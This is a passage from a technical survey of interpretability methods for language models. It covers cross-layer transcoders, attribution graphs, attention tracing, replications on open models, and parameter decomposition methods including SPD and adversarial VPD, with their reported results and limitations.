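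Larger dictionaries also split latents into narrower ones. Ameisen and colleagues wrote twelve prompts that Haiku completes with "during" and found no latent that was active on all of them. Latents also became less general as the cross-layer transcoder grew. To make the graphs readable, the researchers group latents with related roles by hand. This grouping loses information, and none of the scores reflect it.

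### Connections that hold for every prompt

An attribution graph explains one prediction. A description of the model would need connections that hold for all prompts. As with single-layer transcoders, the weights supply some of these. In a CLT, the fixed weight from latent s to a later latent t at the same token adds up what s writes at each layer before t:

V(s, t) = Σₗ dₛ(l) · eₜ

The interference described earlier affects these weights too. Ameisen and colleagues found that even among the largest positive weights, a significant proportion connected latents that were never both active in about 150 million tokens.

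They therefore multiplied each weight by E[zₛzₜ]/E[zₜ], which is large when the two latents tend to be active at once. Many more of the strongest connections then made sense. But the correction can do more than remove interference, since some extremely small weights ended up near the top of the list. It also misses suppression. If latent s always prevents latent t from activating, the product zₛzₜ is always zero and the connection disappears from the list.

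The approach worked best in a narrow domain, sums of two numbers below 100. When the researchers kept only the latents active on such problems, they could interpret most of the connections among them. On 36 + 59, one group of latents in Haiku computed that the answer ends in 5, another estimated the answer's size, and later latents combined the two results. Most connections outside such domains remained hard to understand.

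### What frozen attention leaves out

The local replacement model takes its attention patterns from the original model, so an attribution graph shows what information moved between tokens but not why. For example, one prompt mentions visits to an Aunt Sally and breaks off in the next sentence just after the word "Aunt", and Haiku continues it with "Sally". The graph has a strong arrow from the earlier "Sally" to the output, but it doesn't show why the model attended to that word, which is what needs explaining. Ameisen and colleagues say this omission makes their graphs essentially useless in many cases.

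The unexplained attention patterns are a second kind of residue, which the scores do not measure. A graph with no error nodes would have a completeness score of 1 even though it explained none of these patterns. The perturbation tests do not reveal the gap either, because they hold attention fixed in both models.

Kamath, Ameisen and colleagues (2025), in *Tracing Attention Computation Through Feature Interactions*, extend the graphs to cover it. An attention head (one of several units that work in parallel within an attention layer) decides how strongly token q should attend to token k by computing a score,

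score = x_qᵀ W x_k

where x_q and x_k are the residual-stream vectors at the two tokens and W is a fixed matrix. If an SAE rewrites each vector as a sum of latents plus a constant and an error, the score becomes a sum of terms of the form

zᵢ zⱼ (dᵢᵀ W dⱼ)

with one term for each pair of a latent i at q and a latent j at k, plus terms that involve the constants and the errors. Listing the largest terms shows which pairs of latents attracted the head's attention. With 100 active latents at each token there are 10,000 pairs, so the account of attention can be much longer than the account of the activations.

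For the Aunt Sally prompt, the relevant heads attended to names in general and, more specifically, to names of aunts and uncles. When the researchers removed the latents for aunts' and uncles' names from what these heads read at "Sally", the model stopped repeating "Sally" and offered generic aunt names. In a multiple-choice question about the year the Second World War ended, heads attended to the option with an active "correct answer" latent. Moving that latent to another option changed the model's answer. The original attribution graphs for these prompts showed neither mechanism.

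When two transcoder latents are several layers apart, the number of routes through attention heads between them grows exponentially with the distance. Kamath and colleagues avoided this by placing an SAE on the residual stream at every layer, so that each arrow in the graph spans only one layer. They had also tried sparse replacements for the attention layers and SAEs on attention outputs, but errors accumulated until error nodes dominated the graphs. With residual-stream SAEs, however, connections through the MLPs are no longer linear, so explaining attention this way meant giving up the main advantage of transcoders. The method also explains a head's raw scores better than its final attention pattern, because a head may attend to one token because others have low scores. *Decomposing Query-Key Feature Interactions Using Contrastive Covariances* instead splits the space in which the scores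 are computed into a few interpretable parts.

A chess-playing network offers an example of replacing attention as well as the MLPs. Lin, Jin and colleagues (2026), in *Tracing the Thought of a Grandmaster-level Chess-Playing Transformer*, studied Leela Chess Zero, which treats the 64 squares of the board as tokens. They trained a transcoder for each MLP and a sparse substitute called Lorsa for each attention layer. The activation of a Lorsa latent at square i is

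zᵢ = Σⱼ Aᵢⱼ (w · xⱼ)

where w is the direction that the latent reads at every square j, and A is an attention pattern that the latent computes with its own weights. Only a few latents are active at each square, and each writes in one direction. A researcher can therefore see which squares contributed to a latent, though the weights that produce the pattern A still need an explanation of their own.

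Three chess players rated how consistent the latents' activations were on a scale from 1 to 5. Transcoder latents averaged 4.15, Lorsa latents 3.73 and ordinary neurons 2.05. The players saw the Lorsa latents without their attention patterns, which may have lowered the score. Lin and colleagues also wrote and tested explicit rules for some latents. One latent seemed to mark the starting square of the network's preferred move. 88% of its activations were on such squares, but it was active on only 1.7% of all such squares. Lin and colleagues attribute gaps like this to feature splitting. A label can therefore be accurate whenever a latent is active but nearly useless for predicting when it will be active, and reconstruction error does not measure this gap.

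To measure an arrow in their graphs, they subtract a latent's contribution in the chess network and run the rest normally, so attention patterns can change instead of being frozen. In one position, White could give checkmate in one move, but the network gave that move a probability of 28.8% and another move 35.8%. They traced the checkmate's low probability to latents that gave too much weight to a defensive problem around one of White's pawns. This kind of work is easier for a chess network than for a language model because researchers can check labels against the exact rules of chess.

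### Checks on open models

Outside researchers cannot inspect Haiku or its CLT. In May 2025, Anthropic's *Open-sourcing circuit tracing tools* announced software that makes attribution graphs for models with public weights. Other groups have since trained their own transcoders.

In *Planning or Improvisation?*, Jacopin (2026) tested one of the best-known findings about Haiku. Given the line "He saw a carrot and had to grab it," the model wrote a second line ending in "rabbit". Lindsey and colleagues found latents for "rabbit" and "habit" active on the line break, before the model had written any of the second line. When they suppressed these latents and activated one for "green", the final word changed only if they intervened at the line break, which suggested that the model had chosen its rhyme in advance.

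Jacopin tried the same kind of intervention on four models with 0.6 to 2.6 billion weights, using public CLTs. Jacopin measured the redirect ratio, which is the injected word's highest probability with the intervention divided by its probability without it. The table gives five of the seven combinations.

| Model | CLT size | Rhyme | Probability before | Highest probability | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
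| Gemma 2 2B | 426,000 latents | -out | 4.8 × 10⁻⁸ | 0.48 | 9,974,880 |
| Llama 3.2 1B | 524,000 latents | -ee | 1.1 × 10⁻⁶ | 0.85 | 806,260 |
| Qwen3-0.6B | 16,000 per layer | -ation | 2.7 × 10⁻⁷ | 0.009 | 33,860 |
| Qwen3-0.6B | 20,000 per layer | -ation | 2.7 × 10⁻⁷ | 1.5 × 10⁻⁶ | 5.4 |
| Qwen3-1.7B | 20,000 per layer | -ation | 2.1 × 10⁻⁷ | 8.2 × 10⁻⁷ | 3.8 |

The ratios differ by more than six orders of magnitude, which Jacopin attributes to the CLTs rather than the models. The highest and lowest ratios come from different models and rhymes as well as different CLTs, so the two Qwen3-0.6B rows are a fairer comparison. With the same model and rhyme, one CLT gave a ratio about 6,000 times as high as the other. But each ratio comes from one prompt, and in one combination injecting a different latent changed the ratio from 3.5 to 33,860, so the choice of latent can matter as much as the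 choice of CLT. The ratios also exaggerate the effect of the interventions, because the injected word's probability was near zero to begin with. Only the Gemma and Llama interventions made the word likely enough to affect the text.

The intervention worked at a single position in every combination, as it had in Haiku, but that position was at or next to the end of the prompt, just before the rhyming word. Intervening at the line break had no effect on the rhyme. This might have been because the public CLTs, which are between ten and two thousand times smaller than Haiku's, had missed the latents for planned words. Jacopin had also found latents by the words they promote, which favours latents that act just before a word appears, whereas Lindsey and colleagues had traced a graph back from the output.

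In a further experiment without a CLT, Jacopin copied the entire residual stream at the line break, at every layer, from a nearly identical poem with a different rhyme. The rhyme changed in 11 of 1,260 lines, compared with 4 without the copying. A poor dictionary cannot explain this result because no transcoder was involved, so these small models probably do not store a rhyme at the line break. Jacopin presents the findings as a limit on how far the Haiku result generalises, not as a refutation. He also cites Hanna and Ameisen, who found rhyme planning in Qwen3 models and argued that it emerges with scale.

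*What Happens Inside Agent Memory?* (Mao, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) studies how language models store and retrieve facts from earlier conversations, using public per-layer transcoders for Qwen3 models with 0.6 to 14 billion weights. For the smallest model, the replacement chose the same top token as the original 98.7% of the time, much higher than the 50% for the 18-layer model.

This does not show that per-layer transcoders are better than CLTs. Mao and colleagues' replacement model takes its attention patterns and scaling factors from the original, whereas the 18-layer model's replacement computed its own from activations that were already wrong. The 18-layer test also excluded every prompt on which the original model was confident. Mao and colleagues use highly structured prompts, one of which allows only four answers (add, update, delete or none), and this makes agreement easier. Error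 terms would also raise agreement, and a full set would make it 100% by construction.

High agreement also did not ensure that the researchers found the latents that mattered. They deleted the ten latents that recurred most often in the graphs for each memory operation and compared the effect with that of deleting ten random latents from the same layers. In the smallest model, the difference in the answer's probability was 0.26 for deciding what to do with a memory, but about 0.004 for extracting a fact and 0.012 for answering from memory, and neither of these last two was distinguishable from zero. Mao and colleagues conclude that small models can manage memories before they can reliably extract or use the facts in them. Yet the model answered 34% of the questions correctly. Some of the computation behind those answers may lie in the attention patterns, which the method holds fixed, or be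 spread across more than ten latents.

There is evidence for the latter in the larger models. For extracting facts, deleting more than 20 latents made little further difference in the model with 4 billion weights. In the model with 8 billion, the effect was 0.22 with ten latents deleted and 0.36 with a hundred, and it was still growing at that point. Mao and colleagues take this to mean that larger models spread the same operation over more latents. If so, an explanation of that operation needs more parts as the model grows.

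## Parameter decomposition and the rule that parts sum to the weights

SAEs, transcoders and CLTs are new networks that researchers fit to a model's activations, so their parts need not match anything in the model. Parameter decomposition divides up the model's own weights instead. If θ is the list of all the weights, the goal is to write

θ = P₁ + P₂ + … + P_C

where each component P_c is a list of the same length, and any one input needs only a few of the components. Goodfire's *Towards Scalable Parameter Decomposition*, a post by an interpretability company, compares studying activations alone to watching a program's variables as it runs without ever reading the source code.

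The main argument for working with weights is that they store whatever the model has learned in training. In *Interpretability in Parameter Space*, Braun, Bushnaq and colleagues (2025) give the example of a network that has learned that the sky is blue. They contend that one direction in the space of all weights holds this fact, even though it may be spread over many neurons in several layers. Changing the weights along that direction changes the output on text that draws on the fact, but deleting that component of the weights should make no difference on other text.

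It is easy to find components that sum exactly to the weights. Splitting the weights neuron by neuron works, and so does treating the whole network as a single component. The rule is therefore useful only when combined with the requirements that each input need few components and that each component be simple.

### Attribution-based Parameter Decomposition

Attribution-based Parameter Decomposition (APD), which Braun and colleagues published in January 2025, trains the components with three losses:

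Weight sum: (1/N) ‖θ − Σ P_c‖²

Minimality: D(f(x|θ), f(x|κ))

Simplicity: Σ |λ|^p, with p below 1

Here N is the number of weights, f(x|θ) is the network's output on input x with weights θ, and D measures the difference between two outputs. The researchers call the weight-sum property "faithfulness", but it differs from mechanistic faithfulness, which concerns the computation. For the minimality loss, APD uses gradients to estimate how much each component affects the output on x. It adds up the k components with the highest estimates to get κ, then runs the network with κ as its weights. The λs are the singular values of the matrices in the active components. Penalising the λs pushes most to zero, so each component involves few directions and few layers.

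Braun and colleagues tested APD on toy networks small enough for them to know, or at least to have a good idea, what the right components were. One of these squeezes five numbers, most of them usually zero, through a two-dimensional bottleneck and tries to recover them:

x̂ = ReLU(WᵀWx + b)

Each column of W matters only when the corresponding input is nonzero, so the right components are five matrices that each keep one column of W and are zero elsewhere. Standard matrix factorisations such as singular value decomposition cannot find them, because they split a matrix with two rows into at most two pieces. APD found all five, and it also worked on a larger version with 40 inputs and 10 dimensions. The table compares the recovered columns with the true ones and includes results from APD's successor, SPD.

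| Toy network | Method | Cosine similarity to true column | Length relative to true column |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 inputs, 2 dimensions | APD | 0.998 | 0.893 |
| 5 inputs, 2 dimensions | SPD | 1.000 | 0.993 |
| 40 inputs, 10 dimensions | APD | 0.996 | 0.935 |
| 40 inputs, 10 dimensions | SPD | 1.000 | 1.010 |

APD's directions were almost perfect, but its columns were 6 to 11% too short, much like the shrinkage in SAEs.

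In a harder test, a network with 50 neurons had to compute x + ReLU(x) for each of 100 inputs. APD found a component for each of the 100 functions, even though each function used many neurons and each neuron contributed to many functions. But some components also included part of a second function, and this happened more often when the researchers split the 50 neurons between two layers.

APD does not scale well. Every component is as large as the whole network, so a thousand components take a thousand times the network's memory. Its results were also very sensitive to k, the number of active components, which nobody would know in advance for a language model.

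### Stochastic Parameter Decomposition

Bushnaq, Braun and Sharkey (2025), in *Stochastic Parameter Decomposition*, addressed both problems in June of that year. Their method, SPD, splits each weight matrix into subcomponents of rank one:

W ≈ Σ u_c v_cᵀ

Given an activation vector a, subcomponent c adds (v_c · a) u_c to the matrix's output, so it reads along the direction v_c and writes along the direction u_c. Storing one subcomponent of a 768-by-3,072 matrix takes 3,840 numbers, compared with 2.4 million for the whole matrix. A matrix can have more subcomponents than rows or columns, which allows for superposition. If a mechanism spans several directions or layers, researchers have to assemble it afterwards from subcomponents that are needed together.

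SPD also replaces the fixed k with a learned estimate of what each input needs. A small network predicts each subcomponent's causal importance g_c(x), a number from 0 to 1. SPD then multiplies the subcomponent by a random mask

m_c = g_c + (1 − g_c) r_c, with r_c drawn uniformly between 0 and 1

and trains the masked network to give the original output. With an importance of 1, the mask is always 1 and the subcomponent stays intact. With an importance of 0, the mask can be anything from 0 to 1, so the output must survive full removal, partial removal or none. The complete loss is

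weight-sum loss + β₁ D(all layers masked) + β₂ D(one layer masked at a time) + β₃ Σ g_c^p

Without the last term, the predictor could declare every subcomponent fully important and SPD would never remove anything.

SPD recovered the toy networks' columns with almost no shrinkage. It also handled a three-layer network that computed 102 functions with 51 neurons, although the results depended somewhat on the random starting point. SPD's results still depended on β₃, the strength of the importance penalty. If β₃ was too low, several subcomponents shared one function, and if it was too high, importances fell well below 1 and the output error grew. Researchers can recognise a good setting in a toy network because they know roughly how many parts to expect, but they don't know this for a language model.

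Another test inserted an identity matrix, which copies its input unchanged, into the two-dimensional bottleneck. SPD split it into two subcomponents, the fewest possible, rather than one for each of the five features. Bushnaq and colleagues credit the weight-sum rule with preventing this kind of feature splitting. To see how it could, suppose the five features point to the corners of a regular pentagon, and let fᵢ be a vector of length 1 towards corner i. The piece fᵢfᵢᵀ alone copies feature i perfectly, but the five pieces add up to 2.5 times the identity matrix. Scaling each piece to 40% makes the sum exact, but each piece then copies only 40% of its own feature and depends on the others for the rest. A transcoder's parts don't have to sum to the weights, so it can keep splitting features.

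In the 50-neuron network, SPD split the matrix going into the neurons into 100 subcomponents, one per function, as APD had done. The methods disagreed on the matrix coming out of the neurons. APD had found about 100 components, while SPD found 50 subcomponents that were active together on every input, which amounts to a single component covering the whole matrix. Bushnaq and colleagues believe SPD is right and that APD erred because k was badly chosen. They had been unsure beforehand which answer to expect, so the result for this matrix is not an independent check.

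In *paper stochastic parameter decomposition*, a discussion on the forum LessWrong, a reader blamed the weight-sum rule for this result. The reader argued that if the same weights take part in several computations, the parts should add up to more than the weights, as the five full-strength pieces do in the pentagon example. One of the paper's authors replied that in their theory of superposition, the weights of the separate circuits do add up to the network's weights. Although activations can represent more features than they have dimensions, a network cannot have more circuits than weights. The author also saw no reason to split a matrix up by feature if it only applies one linear map to all the features together.

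The disagreement is partly about what to count as a mechanism, and reconstruction error cannot settle it. The author did concede that the 50-neuron network was a weaker test than the researchers had hoped, because later analysis suggested it was not computing in superposition.

### First uses on transformers

Language models are transformers, which are built from the attention and MLP layers described earlier. Christensen and Smith (2025), in *Decomposition of Small Transformer Models*, first tried SPD on a toy transformer with two attention layers and no MLPs. A special token appeared once within each sequence and again at the end, and the model had to predict the token that had followed it the first time. This takes two steps. In the first layer, the token after the special one receives information about which token precedes it. In the second, the final token attends to that token and copies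 it.

SPD recovered both steps. It used a single subcomponent in five of the six query, key and value matrices and 11 in the second layer's value matrix, which has to carry the identity of any of 128 tokens. The KL divergence from the original output was only 0.0001. The first layer's attention patterns matched the original much less closely, with a KL divergence of 0.385. The mismatch may come from positions that do not affect the answer.

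The researchers then applied SPD to part of GPT-2 small using two sentences, "Kobe Bryant plays the sport of basketball" and a similar one about Tiger Woods and golf. The two sentences needed 96 subcomponents. Two in the first MLP were active only on the tokens "obe" and "Bryant". Suppressing their directions in the original model sharply lowered the probability of "basketball" and had little effect on the golf sentence. When the researchers suppressed the Woods direction, the model could still name Tiger Woods when asked for the most famous golfer, so the edit removed the link from athlete to sport but not the link from sport to athlete.

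Christensen and Smith also found that, with so little data, SPD could write new mechanisms into weights that the two sentences did not use. For example, it could add a subcomponent to the last layer that simply promotes "golf". As long as the other subcomponents contain its exact negative, the total still equals the original weights. SPD can then treat everything else as unnecessary and explain the sentence with a single part that the model does not have. Random masking may miss this, because the shortcut and the original weights both produce "golf", and mixtures of the two probably do too. Christensen and Smith made such shortcuts harder to learn by masking only a random selection of layers at a time, so that a shortcut had to work alongside the model's original layers. Using more data also helps, since a part that always promotes "golf" would ruin the predictions for most other sentences.

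### What an exact sum guarantees

SPD's subcomponents only approximately add up to the weights. In their 2026 decomposition of a small language model, Bushnaq and colleagues made the sum exact by adding a Δ-component to each matrix:

Δ = W − Σ u_c v_cᵀ

Δ is defined as W minus the sum of the subcomponents, so adding it to them gives W whatever the subcomponents are. If they were all zero, Δ would be the entire matrix and the sum would still be exact. Similarly, a local replacement model matches the original because error nodes supply whatever the CLT does not reconstruct.

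A local replacement model keeps its error nodes switched on, but Bushnaq and colleagues set the causal importance of the Δ-component to zero on every input, so the decomposition has to work without it. They also penalise the size of Δ, because it can have any rank and could hide a complicated computation. The main test of the decomposition is how the output changes when Δ is removed.

Even a decomposition that passes that test may explain nothing. Bushnaq and colleagues describe a decomposition with one component for each data point, chosen only to give the right output on that point, and a remainder equal to the weights minus those components. For example, a one-layer model with output 3x₁ + x₂ has weights (3, 1). If the data consist of the points (1, 1) and (1, 2), the outputs are 4 and 5.

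| Component | Weights | Needed on |
|---|---|---|
| A | (4, 0) | (1, 1) |
| B | (5, 0) | (1, 2) |
| Remainder | (−6, 1) | Neither |

The three components add up to (3, 1), and each data point needs only one of them to reproduce the model's output exactly, so the decomposition is perfect by every measure so far. Yet A and B ignore x₂, which the model uses, and both are wrong for a new input such as (2, 1), where the model outputs 7 but A gives 8 and B gives 10. They form a lookup table that anyone could build from the model's outputs without looking at its weights.

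With a remainder allowed, the weight-sum rule also no longer prevents splitting in the pentagon example. The five full-strength pieces add up to 2.5 times the identity matrix instead of the identity itself, but a remainder of −1.5 times the identity corrects the sum exactly. To prevent splitting, the rule must be combined with a stricter test of what counts as unneeded.

### Parts that cancel

The lookup table passes because the test removes all the supposedly unneeded parts at once. A truly unneeded part should not change the output whether it is present or absent, but leaving B in place on the input (1, 1) changes the output from 4 to 4 + 5 = 9.

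Components that are real parts of the weights can also cause this problem. For example, a model with weights (2, 4, −4) can be divided into P = (2, 0, 0), Q = (0, 4, 0) and R = (0, 0, −4). On the input (1, 1, 1), Q and R cancel.

| Parts left in place | Output on (1, 1, 1) |
|---|---|
| P, Q and R | 2 |
| P | 2 |
| P and Q | 6 |
| P and R | −2 |

Removing Q and R together doesn't change the output, so someone who only removed them as a pair would conclude that P alone explains it. But removing just one of them makes the output wrong.

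This matters when researchers combine explanations of different inputs. On (1, 1, 0), the output is 6 and requires P and Q. If the explanation of (1, 1, 1) lists only P, the combined list is P and Q, which gives 6 on (1, 1, 1) instead of 2. If it lists all three parts, the combined list gives the right output on both inputs. Explanations of single inputs can be combined into an explanation of the model only if the parts required for one input don't change the output on other inputs.

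The remedy is to require that unneeded parts be removable in any combination and to any degree. Using masks, the condition is

f(x | masked weights) ≈ f(x | W) for every choice of masks with g_c ≤ m_c ≤ 1

With P in place, the output on (1, 1, 1) is 2 + 4m_Q − 4m_R. It stays at 2 for every allowed choice of m_Q and m_R only if Q and R both have an importance of 1. The lookup table fails the same test.

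The test's result can depend on how the weights are grouped. If Q and R formed a single component, (0, 4, −4), one mask would scale both, so they would always cancel on this input and the component would not be needed there. Bushnaq and colleagues group their subcomponents only after training, which makes their test stricter than a test on full components would be. They do not know whether this matters in practice.

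The language model decomposition has about 9,800 subcomponents that are unneeded at a typical token but regularly used elsewhere. There are about 2^9,800 ways to switch them on and off, even without partial removal, so no one can test every combination. SPD therefore samples masks at random, which can badly underestimate the worst case. Suppose 100 pairs of parts each contribute +0.04 and −0.04 to an output. Random masks typically change the total by about 0.16, because most of the errors cancel, but removing only the negative parts changes it by 4. The 2026 method therefore adds an adversary that searches for damaging combinations during training, though a longer search than the one used in training still finds masks that severely damage the output.

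### Where the residue can still sit

In that decomposition, removing the Δ-components accounts for only an estimated 0.01 of the 0.23 loss increase mentioned earlier. The rest appeared when Bushnaq and colleagues also removed every subcomponent with a causal importance of zero, so almost all of the increase came from parts that the decomposition had wrongly classed as unnecessary. The Δ-components are still not negligible, since removing them alone was equivalent to losing nearly 18% of the pretraining compute.

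Much of the residue thus consists of pieces that researchers have already separated and can inspect, which is an improvement on an unstructured error vector. But each piece may matter only slightly on any one input, and an explanation that lists thousands of slight effects is long. Bushnaq and colleagues suggest ranking subcomponents by how much they matter, so that researchers could choose between a short, rough explanation and a longer, more accurate one.

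Other weights are not decomposed at all. Bushnaq and colleagues split the 24 matrices in the model's attention and MLP layers but left out the embedding matrix, which turns tokens into vectors and, in this model, also turns the final vectors into next-token scores. With 768 numbers for each of 50,277 tokens, it holds about 39 million of the model's 67 million weights. It is a table with one row per token, so it probably contains less unexplained computation than its size suggests, but the subcomponents do not explain what is in the rows. *Weights Read and Write Features* (2026) decomposes 72 matrices in GPT-2 small, six for each of its 12 layers, and also leaves out the embeddings. APD and SPD treat biases, the constants that a layer adds to its output, as a single part that is always active.

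Some computation happens even where no part is active. Christensen and Smith point out that an attention head with no active query or key subcomponents still attends equally to every available token. If complexity were measured by counting active parts, that step would have a complexity of zero.

The last place where computation can remain unexplained is the nonlinearities, where the contributions of different subcomponents combine. Suppose two subcomponents send 3 and −2 to a neuron that clips negative values to zero. The neuron outputs 1, but the inputs would give 3 and 0 separately, so understanding each subcomponent alone does not reveal what they do together. Bushnaq and colleagues trace how strongly subcomponents influence one another, but they acknowledge that their graphs cannot compute the model's output and do not yet explain its full computation. A preliminary analysis suggested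 that the interactions may be simpler than the worst case, but they call this evidence far from definitive. None of the loss figures measure this gap, because a decomposed model runs on the original nonlinearities and could match the original's loss exactly while the interactions between its parts remained unexplained.

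## Adversarial parameter decomposition of a small language model

SPD's random removals can miss the most damaging combinations of parts. When Bushnaq and colleagues trained decompositions this way, a deliberate search could find removals that made the reconstruction worse than random. Their 2026 method, adVersarial Parameter Decomposition, builds such a search into training. They abbreviate it VPD because an earlier method already used the acronym APD.

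The researchers applied adversarial parameter decomposition (VPD) to a four-layer language model they had trained on about 52 billion tokens of general text. They decomposed about 28 million of its 67 million weights, leaving out the embedding matrix.

### Five losses

Training adjusts the subcomponents and the network that predicts their causal importance g. It minimises

0.5 · KL(adversarial) + 0.5 · KL(random) + 0.0002 · importance + 0.0001 · frequency + 10⁷ · mean(Δ²)

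Both KL terms measure how much the predictions differ from the original model's when training scales down supposedly unneeded subcomponents. The random term comes from SPD. Bushnaq and colleagues kept it because it prevents training from stalling early and from focusing on worst cases at the expense of typical ones.

The importance term keeps the number of needed subcomponents small by summing g^p over all subcomponents, where g is a subcomponent's importance. The exponent p starts at 2 and falls steadily to 0.4. An importance of 0.1 therefore adds 0.01 to the term at the start and 0.40 at the end, and this growing penalty pushes small values to zero.

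The frequency term discourages subcomponents that do two unrelated jobs. The researchers had noticed some that did one job when the input pointed along their read direction and another when it pointed the opposite way. Splitting such a subcomponent in two doesn't lower the importance term, because one subcomponent is still needed each time. It does lower the frequency term, which grows slightly faster than the number of tokens, n, on which a subcomponent is needed, roughly as n · log₂(1 + n). The penalty is about 4,480 for one subcomponent needed on 500 tokens, and about 3,990 in total for two needed on 250 tokens each.

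The last term is the penalty on the size of the Δ-components.

### How the adversary works

In SPD's masks, a random number r between 0 and 1 sets how much of each unneeded subcomponent stays on. The adversary optimises these numbers instead of drawing them at random. It calculates how the KL divergence would change if each r rose slightly, moves every r a small step in the direction that increases the divergence, and brings any value outside the range from 0 to 1 back into it. It also controls how much of each Δ-component stays on.

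During training, the adversary carries its r values over from one batch of text to the next and updates them three times per step, because starting a new search at every step would take too much compute. To test the finished decomposition, the researchers start from new values, search for longer and apply the same values to every passage in a batch.

The published dimensions of the network that predicts the importances imply about 540 million weights, eight times as many as the language model has. By a rough count, training this network took about twice as much compute as training the language model. It reads the activations entering all 24 decomposed matrices, at later tokens as well as earlier ones. The later tokens are relevant because a subcomponent that marks a word for later attention matters only if some later word attends to it. Because the network relies on these activations, nobody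 can tell which subcomponents a text needs without first running the original model on it.

### Size and fidelity

VPD had room for 38,912 subcomponents. At the end of training, 9,972 were in use (average importance above one in a million). Each token required an average of 205 subcomponents, or 2.1% of those in use. The average per layer ranged from 19 in layer 1 to 92 in layer 3, counting layers from 0.

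These parts reproduce more or less of the model's performance depending on what happens to the unneeded ones. Every row in the table except the original model's leaves out the Δ-components.

| Subcomponents kept | Loss | Pretraining compute recovered |
|---|---|---|
| Original model | 2.71 | 100% |
| All, at full strength | 2.72 | 82.4% |
| All, with random masks | 2.84 | 26.9% |
| Only those with importance above 0 | 2.94 | 11.8% |
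| Only those with importance above 0.1 | 2.95 | 11.3% |
| All, scaled by their importance | 2.99 | 9.4% |
| Only those with importance above 0.5 | 3.02 | 8.0% |

When every subcomponent is at full strength, only Δ is missing, so the 82.4% shows how closely the subcomponents add up to the weights. It does not show whether the decomposition is good, because a poor one can also add up exactly. In *Brain Dump on Parameter Decompositions, Transcoders, etc*, guydar likewise calls SPD's sum rule a constraint that is not very strong by itself.

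Random masks are an intermediate case. An unneeded subcomponent stays on at half strength on average, so it can still contribute to the prediction.

Keeping only the subcomponents with an importance above 0 tests whether the explanation, a list of roughly 205 subcomponents for a token, is enough to produce the model's prediction. The score of 11.8% suggests that the lists leave out much of what the model learned in the rest of its training.

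The 11.8% would mean less if Bushnaq and colleagues had trained for it directly, because the importance network could then encode the answer in its choice of parts. Choosing 205 parts out of 9,972 can convey about 1,400 bits, while identifying a token from the vocabulary takes fewer than 16. Bushnaq and colleagues say that adding this test to the training loss would make nearly perfect scores trivial without explaining any more of the model, and they left it out. The adversary also makes such signalling difficult because it can switch the unlisted parts back on.

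The paper compares VPD, which recovered between 8 and 27% while replacing matrices in every layer, with the GPT-4 autoencoder, which recovered 10% at a single layer. The paper's caution about comparing models that may differ in how efficiently they used their training compute applies here.

The upper end of that range comes from random masks, which leave the unneeded parts partly on, so 8 to 12% is the fairer comparison with the autoencoder's 10%. The autoencoder's model is also far larger, and Gao and colleagues found that larger models were harder to reconstruct. On the other hand, the small model trained on nearly 800 tokens per weight, which is a lot for its size. Its loss was probably falling very slowly by the end, which would lower VPD's compute scores. Decomposing a whole small model can score about as well as decomposing one layer of a huge one, but this comparison doesn't show which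 method is better. To compare methods on the same model, Bushnaq and colleagues also trained transcoders on the small one.

### How much robustness to demand

The adversarial test used 128 passages of 512 tokens each. The KL divergence from the original model rose steeply as the search continued.

| Steps of adversarial search | KL divergence |
|---|---|
| 20 | 0.83 |
| 40 | 1.35 |
| 80 | 3.84 |
| 160 | 25.3 |
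| 320 | 40.2 |

A model that gave all 50,277 tokens the same probability would have a KL divergence of at most ln 50,277, or 10.8. After 160 steps, the predictions were therefore worse than a uniform guess. After 20 steps, they were damaged but still usable, and the text the model generated made some sense. All the damage came from changing parts that the decomposition had rated as at least partly unneeded.

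Training against the adversary improved the explanation as well as the worst case. Bushnaq and colleagues trained another decomposition with the same settings but without the adversarial term. It had a higher loss, especially when they removed nearly all of each unneeded part.

They argue that complete robustness should not be required. If a network computes in superposition, circuits that are idle on a given text still add a little noise to the output. The noise mostly cancels, so the network still works and it seems reasonable to call those circuits unneeded. But an unrestricted adversary can remove the circuits whose noise is negative and keep those whose noise is positive, so the noise adds up, as with the 100 cancelling pairs in the previous section. A decomposition could pass such a test only by listing the idle circuits as needed, which would make the explanation much longer and hardly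 more useful.

This is why the adversary has to use the same r values across many texts in the test. Suppose someone wants to erase a model's knowledge of biology by deleting the subcomponents it needs only on biology texts. Those deletions are very unlikely to match the noise on an unrelated sentence, and if they did, only that sentence would go wrong. But a systematic flaw in the decomposition could spoil the edited model's output on many texts that have nothing to do with biology.

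The steep rise in the table is unlikely to be noise on single texts, because one set of r values had to work for all 128 passages. But the adversary had tens of thousands of values to adjust, so it may have overfitted to those passages. If the same removals also caused damage on new text, that would be evidence of a systematic flaw. Bushnaq and colleagues suspect that substantially more robustness is achievable, and they describe their adversary as relatively primitive.

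Bushnaq and colleagues have no firm answer to how robust a decomposition must be to removals. They suggest asking which removals a researcher might realistically make, and on which texts, and requiring the decomposition to withstand those. This is a sensible standard for editing, because the researcher can test an edit before relying on it. It is less reassuring for someone who wants to know that a list of parts contains everything relevant to a dangerous behaviour, since a rare exception could be what they are looking for. Bushnaq and colleagues accept that an explanation without the idle circuits is only mostly faithful, but they think the shorter description is usually worth the loss.

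### What robustness does to the length of an explanation

The researchers also looked for the subcomponents behind individual predictions. After "The princess lost", the model gives "her" a probability of 0.586. They kept the subcomponents fixed and searched for the smallest set that still made "her" likely. In one version of the search, the set only had to work with everything else removed. In the other, it also had to work under random and adversarial removal of the rest.

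| Prediction | Parts kept without the robustness requirement | Parts kept with it |
|---|---|---|
| "The princess lost" → "her" | 6 | 150 |
| "The prince lost" → "his" | 6 | 160 |
| Closing an angle bracket after "u, v" | 14 | 158 |

Four of the six parts for "her" carry the information that a princess is female from "princess" to "lost", using attention in layer 3. The other two respond to the verb and make an object pronoun more likely. With only these six parts, the probability of "her" rises to 0.895, well above the full model's. Adversarial removal of the other parts lowers it to below 0.0005. A set of 14 parts, selected to be robust to random removal, failed in the same way. Both sets include a real mechanism for predicting "her", but they leave out the parts that suppress competing predictions.

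Part of the difference in length comes from the settings. For "her", the penalty on the number of parts was 11 times as strong in the search that found six parts as in the one that found 150. The bracket example is less affected, because the penalty there was only twice as strong, and a search with both the adversary and the stronger penalty still found 162 parts for predicting a bracket after "u".

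Removing parts from the original model supports the longer list. When the researchers removed the relevant attention output subcomponents in layer 1, the probability of the closing bracket fell from 0.547 to 0.015. The same removal left the probability at about 1 in the 158-part explanation with everything else switched off. Under adversarial masking, the probability fell to 0.021, close to the original model's result. Bushnaq and colleagues conclude that many circuits other researchers have published, which were found without an adversary, probably also leave out much of the computation.

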